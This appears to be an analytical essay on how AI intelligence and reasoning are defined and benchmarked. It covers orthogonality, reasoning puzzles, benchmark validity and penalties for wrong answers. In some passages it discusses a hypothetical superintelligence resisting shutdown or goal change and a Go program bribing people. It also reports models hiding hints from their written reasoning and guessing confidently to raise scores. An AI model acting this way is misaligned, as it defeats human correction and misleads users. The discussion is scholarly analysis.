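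Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Chollet assumes one range of tasks fits human experience, although people's abilities and circumstances differ. Chollet partly answers this by using only tasks that rely on knowledge humans probably have from birth, such as that objects don't vanish and that some things pursue goals. This excludes language and learned symbols, including arrows. ARC-AGI-3, a test built on this definition, is therefore less likely to penalise someone without schooling than a vocabulary test is. But making a test fairer to different people doesn't show which tasks deserve the most weight.

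It is also debatable whether efficient learning is the right thing to measure. Legg and Hutter left resource use out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Their example concerns brain size rather than experience, and they noted that their measure does reward agents that learn quickly from data. Still, Chollet's formula gives little credit for what a system already knows. A navigator who took forty years to learn the stars might score below an apprentice who learned a quarter as many stars in one year. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's definition, seems right that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but probably not everything people mean by the word. In *Definitional alignment before capability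 alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares Chollet's definition with one based on performance and another based on a profile of abilities, and concludes that the three describe different quantities rather than provide estimates of the same one.

Anyone measuring learning efficiency has to decide which resource a learner should use sparingly. Chollet counts information, because that seems the most useful for current research, but mentions time, energy, computation and risk as alternatives. A learner driver who masters junctions after three near misses has used little information, but her instructor may prefer a student who needs thirty lessons and has no near misses.

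### Intelligence in arguments about superintelligence

Writers on the dangers of AI often define intelligence without regard to whether an agent's goals are good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or working out how to reach any given goal. A skilled swindler is intelligent in this sense. So is an imaginary machine that turns the whole world into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

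Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a well-known argument shifts between this sense and a wider one. They reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction.

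Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a system that far exceeds them should be able to do the same. This makes the second premise doubtful, because the system might realise that making paperclips is not worth destroying the world.

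If "intelligence" means only instrumental reasoning, Müller and Cannon accept the second premise but doubt the first. Programs already play the board game Go far better than people, and they are harmless because they consider nothing but the board. A dangerous Go program would have to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that a bribe might help. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can look beyond the board in this way could not also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding which battles are worth fighting. They argue that a system that can threaten humanity would need to be more like the general.

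Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maker could certainly ask itself whether to protect ecosystems instead. But it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Since it will usually make more of them by keeping its goal, it will keep it. (Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal, and offers it a mountain of them if it does.)

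Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it is better at avoiding false beliefs. The Go program can consider the thought that killing everyone would be bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the thought may be false, in which case the program's intelligence will keep it from accepting the thought.

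This reply assumes that "bad" has no meaning independent of the agent's own goals, and Häggström admits to some circularity. If there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them is enough to make it act on them, the paperclip maker would give up its plan, unless morality happened to favour paperclips. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but is not certain, and concludes that this possibility reduces the risk without eliminating it.

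Häggström seems to have the stronger argument on whether the risk is real. Müller and Cannon show that people sometimes improve their goals by thinking about them. To rule out the danger, they would have to show that every sufficiently capable system does this, and plenty of clever people have kept terrible goals all their lives. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't show that a harmful superintelligence is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the thesis as a claim about what is possible and then using it as if it were a stronger one.

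Part of the dispute is also about the word "intelligence." Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage. One can restate the worry without that word by asking whether a system much better than people at planning might pursue something harmful. Defining intelligence can't settle whether better planners tend to have better goals, because that depends on how such systems turn out.

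Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the instrumental sense of intelligence as a value-laden choice. Whether researchers count the ability to judge goals as part of intelligence may affect whether they try to build machines that can object to what their designers want, which is a good reason to consider a definition's consequences. But someone can use the instrumental sense without wanting obedient machines. People who worry about an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense use it because it lets them describe a system as both highly capable and terrible.

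### Adding up skill at different goals

Measuring skill at reaching a single goal is about as neutral as timing a runner. But comparing the intelligence of two agents usually means combining their results on many goals, and the outcome can depend on how much weight each goal gets.

One way to avoid weights would be to call an agent more intelligent only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is more intelligent than another in this sense if all computable environments count. Two agents that behave differently must at some point choose different actions in the same situation. One possible environment leads up to this situation, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second agent nothing, and another does the opposite. For example, a clam would do better than an octopus in an environment that rewards keeping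 still. Ranking agents therefore requires leaving out some environments or giving some more weight than others.

A weight isn't always a value judgment. A firm with delivery robots could weight each kind of street by how often the robots use it, which is a fact about deliveries. But a child runs into the road on very few trips, and the firm would probably want to give that situation more weight than its frequency warrants, which would be a value judgment. If the firm weights situations only by frequency and buys the robot with the highest score, it treats a collision with a child as no worse than any other failure.

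Rewards also need a common scale. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward at 1 in every environment, so perfect play at noughts and crosses can earn as much as perfect surgery. Their measure also gives simpler environments more weight, so noughts and crosses then counts for more. Hardly anyone has these priorities, and in a way Legg and Hutter intended that, but a hospital that chose a system by its score would be acting as if it had them. Chollet's formula at least includes an explicit term for the value of each task, so readers can see what values someone has chosen and disagree with them.

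Researchers could publish the results for each environment and let others choose the weights, as with the driving test's error counts. This works well in the toy case. X earns 0.6 more than Y in the maze and 0.6 less in the card game, so X ranks first whenever the maze has the larger weight. An agent Z that earned 0.2 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game would come last whatever the weights. Someone could still raise Z's rank by adding an environment that rewards only what Z does, but they would then have to explain why that environment matters.

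## What counts as reasoning

In Legg and Hutter's environments, the reward determines how well an agent has done. A reasoning test has no such reward, so someone has to decide which answers are right. Anyone who says that a person reasons well is therefore applying a standard, or norm, and researchers have used at least four.

Deductive logic is the strictest standard for reasoning. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and a good reasoner can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Probability theory is the standard for uncertain beliefs. Under its rules, for example, a person shouldn't think that rain and wind together are more likely than rain alone. A third standard is success in the environment, which depends less on the form of someone's thinking than on how often it leads to true beliefs and good decisions in the situations where they use it.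 The last standard is agreement with careful human judgment, meaning the principles that people would accept after comparing them with many particular cases.

### Four cards and a bank teller

In the 1960s the British psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, marked E, K, 4 and 7. Each had a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they needed to turn over to test whether the four followed the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the logical choice is E and 7. Usually fewer than one person in ten chooses that pair. Most choose E alone or E and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

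Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that choosing the 4 can be sensible when judged by probability theory. Suppose 10% of the guests at a wedding ate oysters and 20% fell ill, and a doctor suspects that everyone who ate the oysters fell ill. Ill guests correspond to the 4 and healthy guests to the 7. If the doctor is right, half of the ill guests ate oysters, but if the oysters were harmless, only 10% did. Among healthy guests, the two figures are 0% and 10%, which are much harder to tell apart. The doctor will therefore usually learn more by questioning an ill guest. This defence works less well for Wason's cards, because he asked about only four of them and anyone can check those with certainty, so it does more to explain why people commonly choose the 4 than to justify that choice.

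In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of a probability error. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. But if 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people had judged by how closely Linda resembled each description.

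The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that "probable" can also mean plausible or well supported in ordinary speech, and that the story about Linda invites this reading. When Klaus Fiedler asked instead how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, the share of people who broke the rule fell from about 90% to about 20%. Gigerenzer also prefers to judge a way of thinking by its success. In a study he did with Daniel Goldstein, fewer than two-thirds of American students knew that San Diego had more people than San Antonio, while all the German students got it right. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, and guessing that the familiar city is bigger works well even though no rule of logic supports it.

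The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further, arguing in 1981 that no experiment could show people to be fundamentally irrational, because norms of reasoning get their authority from what ordinary people would accept on reflection. In his view, a wrong answer could come from a slip, a lack of training or the experimenter's misuse of a norm, but not from a defect in people's basic ability to reason. It is unclear how much reflection this requires. Tversky and Kahneman showed some students a short argument for each answer about Linda, and about two-thirds still preferred the wrong one. Cohen could reply that they hadn't thought for long enough, but then it is hard to imagine any result that would count against his view.

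Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked instead at who gives which answer. In work they summarised in 2000, students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were more likely to give the textbook answers about Linda and about Wason's cards. If the textbooks had the wrong norm, it would be odd for the most able students to share the mistake. On a few other tasks the pattern disappeared, and Stanovich and West took more seriously the possibility that the experimenters were wrong about those. Their argument assumes that the SAT identifies people who think well, so it can't convince anyone who doubts that. Still, the argument makes it likely that most people who miss the Linda question have overlooked the rule and would accept it if they noticed it.

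Researchers can count how many people choose E and 7 in the Wason selection task without a norm of correct reasoning, but they need one to call the other choices errors. Logic and probability theory mostly reflect epistemic values, since they help people avoid false beliefs. But how much it matters when someone breaks the rules of logic or probability depends on what that person is trying to do.

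### Believable conclusions

"All mammals can fly, and whales are mammals, so whales can fly" is a valid argument with an absurd conclusion. "All dogs are animals, and all poodles are animals, so all poodles are dogs" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. People tend to accept invalid arguments like the second and reject valid ones like the first. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this tendency the content effect. Language models show it too. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) credits Andrew Lampinen and colleagues with first showing, in 2024, that models judge arguments more accurately when the content agrees with what they have learned about the world. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the same researchers found the effect in Wason's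 card task.

By the norm of deductive logic this is plainly a failure, because validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. By the norm of success it may not be. Suppose that in everyday life only 10% of arguments for absurd conclusions are valid, and that a reader who checks an argument's form gets it right 80% of the time. If the reader checks such an argument and it seems valid, the probability that it really is valid is

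0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

The reader's best guess is still that the argument is flawed. Assuming a flaw would not help a reader who checks arguments perfectly, or one who meets as many valid absurd arguments as invalid ones.

A 2026 competition for language systems created just such a setting. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the data consisted of 960 short arguments, balanced so that believability gave no clue to validity. The organisers scored each system by

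accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE is the size of the content effect. With both quantities in percentage points, a system with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 10 scores about 26, while a system with 70% accuracy and no content effect scores 70. The organisers evidently cared much more about ignoring content than about getting answers right. That is reasonable for software that will check legal or mathematical arguments. But someone who wanted to predict how jurors will respond to a lawyer's argument would prefer a model that shares the jurors' bias.

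*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that almost removed content from the task by translating each argument into logical formulas and passing them to Prover9, a program that determines validity. Prover9 receives no information about whether whales can fly, although a mistake in the translation could still make the result wrong. In 2025, some children's puzzles drew attention to the question of whether the language model in such a system does any of the reasoning.

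### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They chose puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers on a line swap places in at least (N + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks.

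The models had to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and a simulator checked the list. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it with five disks almost every time. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy collapsed to about zero. As they approached the collapse, they also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

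In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. A solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen also noted that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models got zero for not solving it. Several models did very well when asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

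The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles in a revision. They noted that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker because the collapse came well below 13 disks, as Lawsen acknowledged. With eight disks, the typical first mistake came around move 40 of 255.

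Other researchers let models give their answers in smaller pieces. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, and the model still failed at around eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) had two models move one disk at a time in a simulator that blocked illegal moves. The models failed with even fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they kept returning to the same positions. Each result came from a single run.

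In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with a small non-reasoning model. They asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh context with only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

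Arithmetic explains part of the difference. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, its chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake falls very quickly as the number of moves grows.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

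A steep collapse can therefore happen even if the model is just as good at the last move as at the first. Voting works by making mistakes on single moves extremely rare. But Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that at a few positions in Checker Jumping a model chose the wrong move more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Having the model plan eight moves ahead at these positions helped a good deal. With this method and the strategy in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the version with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of attempts.

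### Whether a program counts

The two sides agreed about many of the facts but applied different norms. Shojaee and colleagues wanted a model to carry out a long procedure without aids. They compared the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, even though software could do it, because the teacher wants to find out what they understand. Lawsen wanted a model to know how to solve the problem, which a short program shows as well as a thousand moves do.

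Each norm suits some purposes. An engineer who needs the moves would want the program, and would think it strange to write them out by hand. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common, and a model may have memorised one. Having a program also doesn't enable a model to do what the program does. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models that had just solved a problem by running code had to solve the next, slightly harder one without running any. Their accuracy was below 1%, even though they could still read the successful program.

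The exam analogy also has a weakness, because a teacher who wants to test understanding of integration wouldn't set a thousand nearly identical integrals and fail anyone who made one slip. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who objected that the puzzles require "computer-like algorithm-following" more than the reasoning that mathematics problems need. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, admitted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that many people also fail with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers precisely to do such tedious work. It is fair to demand this of a computer, but the demand is for reliability, which even a pocket calculator has, rather than for reasoning.

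### Results, process and transfer

People who say that a model doesn't *really* reason may mean that its answers are wrong, that it reaches them in the wrong way, or that its skill doesn't carry over to new problems. Evidence for one of these complaints may be irrelevant to the others.

Correct results are the easiest to establish, since a valid proof is valid however anyone found it. Results have also improved quickly. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that most open models failed the Tower of Hanoi completely with six or more disks. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of attempts and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%, while older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse. The stronger models began to fail at higher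 levels of difficulty than the older ones, but they still failed at the hardest levels. When a result depends on outside help, as with Meyerson and colleagues' voting and ready-made strategy, the credit belongs to the whole system, not the model alone.

Process is harder to observe. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as a sequence of valid steps from start to goal, but for Sudoku their software checks only the finished grid, which a lucky guess could also produce. They also hypothesise that as puzzles get harder, accuracy would decline gradually with genuine reasoning but collapse with pattern matching. The table above counts against this, because the accuracy of a careful worker with a small, constant error rate would collapse too.

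Shojaee and colleagues examined the intermediate steps that models wrote. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution early and then went on trying wrong ones, which looks inefficient. However, written steps are an unreliable record of how a model reaches its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints and selected cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of them. Examining a model's internal computation is more direct. The UFAL-CUNI paper cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that models learn ways of reasoning that are independent of content, but that these are entangled with knowledge about the world. So a model may have the right process, but its knowledge may still interfere with it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science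 as "far from settled".

Tests of transfer change the problem but keep the required reasoning the same. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores. These changes in score also threaten construct validity, since the names have nothing to do with arithmetic. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when the wording varies slightly (Levytam, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, November 2026).

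Requiring skill to transfer between different puzzles is a stricter standard for reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, and suggested that its training data contained fewer examples of River Crossing. Of the models Utsho and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube level, but it often failed on puzzles with many interacting constraints.

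People don't transfer their reasoning very well either. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox replaced Wason's letters and numbers with a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three-quarters of their students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but hardly any of them solved the version with letters and numbers, which has the same logical form. If reasoning requires transfer to any problem of the same form, most of these students were not reasoning about the beer. Under a weaker requirement, they would count as reasoning about familiar rules, but then a model that solves familiar puzzles would count as reasoning about those too.

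## Which tasks a benchmark contains and how answers are scored

The builders of a reasoning benchmark have to choose whether its problems are about letters and numbers or about drinking ages, and that choice can decide whether a model looks like a good reasoner. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks for language models and found that many builders don't explain such choices. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned a benchmark and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen out about three-quarters of these. 29 experts read the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

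About 59% of the papers had missing or contested definitions, and 47% contained no evidence that the benchmark is valid. These percentages are rough, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

A benchmark isn't necessarily flawed because it uses a contested definition. People disagree about what makes a model harmless, and builders who waited for agreement might never test for it. They can state which definition they use, so that readers who prefer another know what the score leaves out. Offering no evidence that a benchmark is valid is harder to excuse, although a benchmark can be valid without it.

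Convenience also influences which tasks a benchmark contains. In 27% of the papers, builders took at least some questions from whatever datasets were at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. This gap comes from reusing an exam written for a different purpose, not from a decision that large numbers don't matter.

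Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions and admit the limits of any data they reuse. They also advise builders to check whether models saw the questions in training, report statistical uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid. Most of this advice requires no opinion about which abilities are worth having. Someone who thinks mathematics is overrated could still use it to improve GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for instance by letting models answer with a mathematical expression so that arithmetic slips aren't counted as bad reasoning. The advice on validity does require a value judgment, because it includes showing that the benchmark is relevant to real applications, and builders must first decide which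 applications those are.

### From SuperGLUE to HELM

Deciding which tasks to include is hardest when a benchmark has a broad name. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE were popular tests of language models around 2019. SuperGLUE combines eight English-language tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. It was meant to provide "a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general-purpose language understanding.

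According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in their 2021 paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a universal benchmark is unattainable. Raji and her colleagues also thought that SuperGLUE's builders had chosen tasks mainly for their easy availability, with little regard for what experts know about understanding language.

The complaint about convenience shows that the eight tasks were not a careful sample, but a careful sample might have ranked the models the same way. A person gets almost the same score for general intelligence (g) from different batteries of varied mental tests, and something similar could hold for language models. Raji and colleagues' argument is stronger for abilities that a benchmark leaves out. Eight tasks in English reveal little about how well a model understands Swahili, so a developer with Swahili-speaking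 customers would need to test that separately.

Researchers at Stanford chose tasks for HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, based on their importance to society, including detecting toxic language. They measured performance in several ways so that goals other than accuracy would not be neglected. They called their tasks and metrics "complex and contested social constructs", identified what was missing from their selection, and planned to revise it as technology and social concerns changed.

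A declared value judgment can still be wrong, but readers can find it and object to it. They may think, for example, that detecting toxic language matters less than translating medical leaflets. Readers of SuperGLUE would have had to guess why it included pronouns but not jokes. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that no benchmark with a leaderboard can be value-neutral, because wanting a simple ranking is itself a social, ethical or political preference. By that standard, a table of running times would also be value-laden. A ranking on one well-defined task seems harmless until someone averages it with others or it starts to influence what people build.

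### How a popular benchmark attracts effort

Suppose two kinds of language model, X and Y, are equally promising, but a popular benchmark happens to contain six tasks that suit X and four that suit Y. X leads slightly at first. Companies then hire people to improve X, chipmakers design chips for it, and students learn it to get jobs. After five years X leads by a wide margin on nearly everything, partly because thousands of people have worked on it. Someone who looks only at the results will conclude that X was the better idea and that the benchmark showed this early.

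This is an example of path dependence, in which early choices make it harder to switch to an alternative later. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare it to the way IQ scores become self-fulfilling when schools give low scorers fewer resources. They cite Sara Hooker, who describes research ideas that won because they suited the available hardware and software, not because they were better. They also cite Nathan Ensmenger's comparison of chess in AI with the fruit fly in biology, where a convenient subject influenced what the whole field later studied.

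Nobody knows how large this effect is for language models. Today's models are neural networks, and we can't tell how well alternatives such as Bayesian models would do with the same money and attention. The alternatives may be less widely used just because they were worse. Funding a few of them generously would test this directly, but it would be expensive.

If developers work towards one benchmark, scores on it may rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. New questions of the same kind can test for this, because scores on them should be lower. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models scored significantly lower on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original problems had appeared in their training data.

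Models don't always score differently on a benchmark's public and private questions. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, which publishes only some of the questions. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that in October 2026, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the averages differed by only 0.2 points.

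### Whether benchmarks oppress anyone

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression to argue that benchmarking exploits and marginalises people, leaves them powerless, and makes one culture's standards the norm for everyone. They mostly don't blame individuals, because well-meaning people following normal practice can together produce an unfair system. But they call the injustice avoidable, because rich companies could change that system.

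Young defines exploitation as a regular transfer of one group's labour to another group's benefit. Branford and Kraft argue that researchers at small laboratories improve scores on benchmarks whose terms others set, and that the companies able to turn those improvements into products are mostly rich. But the same is largely true of chemistry, where a firm with a factory profits from what universities publish. Calling benchmark work exploitation would require showing that researchers have no reasonable alternative. Branford and Kraft argue that refusing to compete on benchmarks harms researchers' careers, but they don't measure the harm.

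The claim about marginalisation has better support. Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 question-answering datasets and found that several contained too many questions about men and about Western places. Branford and Kraft infer that developers have little incentive to pay for training data from outside the West, since that data would not raise their scores. This is plausible, but developers might also neglect a language because few of its speakers pay for software. One could separate the two explanations by checking whether models improve in a language after a benchmark in that language becomes popular.

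Branford and Kraft also write that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it, and that many of the most visible ones only mislead the public and keep outsiders out of the debate. The review they rely on, by Bean and colleagues, doesn't support this. Many papers omit evidence of validity, but their benchmarks may still be valid, and Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics.

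The paper is more convincing about companies' conduct. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, but the public learned this only after OpenAI had used the benchmark to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. These cases are good reasons to distrust scores that companies report about themselves, but weaker reasons to distrust benchmarking, since an independent tester with secret questions could have avoided both problems.

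### When a wrong answer costs points

Even if everyone agrees on the tasks, the scoring rule can change which system wins. Suppose two systems take a test of 100 factual questions. System A answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. System B answers 45 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines the other 50. If only correct answers count, A wins by 60 to 45. If the benchmark also deducts k points for each wrong answer, A scores 60 − 40k and B scores 45 − 5k, so B wins when k is above 3/7.

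A penalty for wrong answers sets a minimum confidence above which answering is worthwhile. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns nothing, someone who is right with probability p gains p − (1 − p)k points on average by answering. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if p is above k / (1 + k), which is 30% when k is 3/7.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | A's score | B's score |
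|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 45 |
| 3/7 | 30% | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 30 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | 0 |

The right penalty depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. A pub quiz team loses nothing by guessing and would choose A. A pharmacist checking doses would prefer B, or perhaps neither, because with a nine-point penalty B scores no better than a system that never answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) draws a similar distinction between facts, which a model should never make up, and new software features, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful.

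Most benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth allows partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under right-or-wrong marking, such guesses can only help the score, because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and declining to answer earns nothing.

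Kalai and colleagues think right-or-wrong marking helps to explain why language models keep stating falsehoods confidently, because developers adjust models to do well on popular benchmarks and so train them to guess confidently, as students do in exams. They think one more test of honesty would hardly help while the other benchmarks reward guessing, so they want builders to change how the popular benchmarks are scored. They prove that guessing maximises the score under right-or-wrong marking, but they don't show how much of models' actual guessing comes from benchmarks.

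"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the instructions for each question state a confidence level t and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but that harm varies from one user to the next. The paper would therefore accept a somewhat arbitrary level, as long as the instructions state it.

Telling systems the penalty in advance makes the comparison fairer. In the table, A guesses just as freely at every penalty, as if it had not been told about one. Suppose A can rank its answers by confidence, and 48 of the top 50 are correct. If A gave only those 50, it would score 48 − 2k and beat B at every penalty. B may also be able to answer more than the 45 questions it got right. If it had answered the 50 questions it declined and got 20 right, it would have beaten A on accuracy by 65 to 60. The scores therefore depend on how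 readily each system guesses as well as on its knowledge.

### Guessing in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) selected partly for economic importance. One question, reprinted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". A wrong answer loses one point, and the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A nearly correct answer, such as 25 when the exact figure is 24.8, neither gains nor loses points. The instructions to models state that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better.

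Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but add that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. *KARL* (2026) avoids the problem by giving correct answers more weight the more often a model declines.

In autumn 2026 two leading models differed in much the same way as A and B. On a revised version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore leads if a wrong answer costs less than about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a required confidence of 35%, and Carbon leads if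 it costs more. (The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so most models scored lower than before without having become any worse.)

Artificial Analysis also publishes an easily misunderstood "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. System A's rate would be 100% (40 out of 40), although 60% of its answers are correct. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in the comparison, but its scores imply a rate of about 69% (22 out of 32) because it often guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

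The hallucination rate a company reports for its own model may measure something else, and the reported figure can change quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Fortune (2026) found that the announcement first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates.

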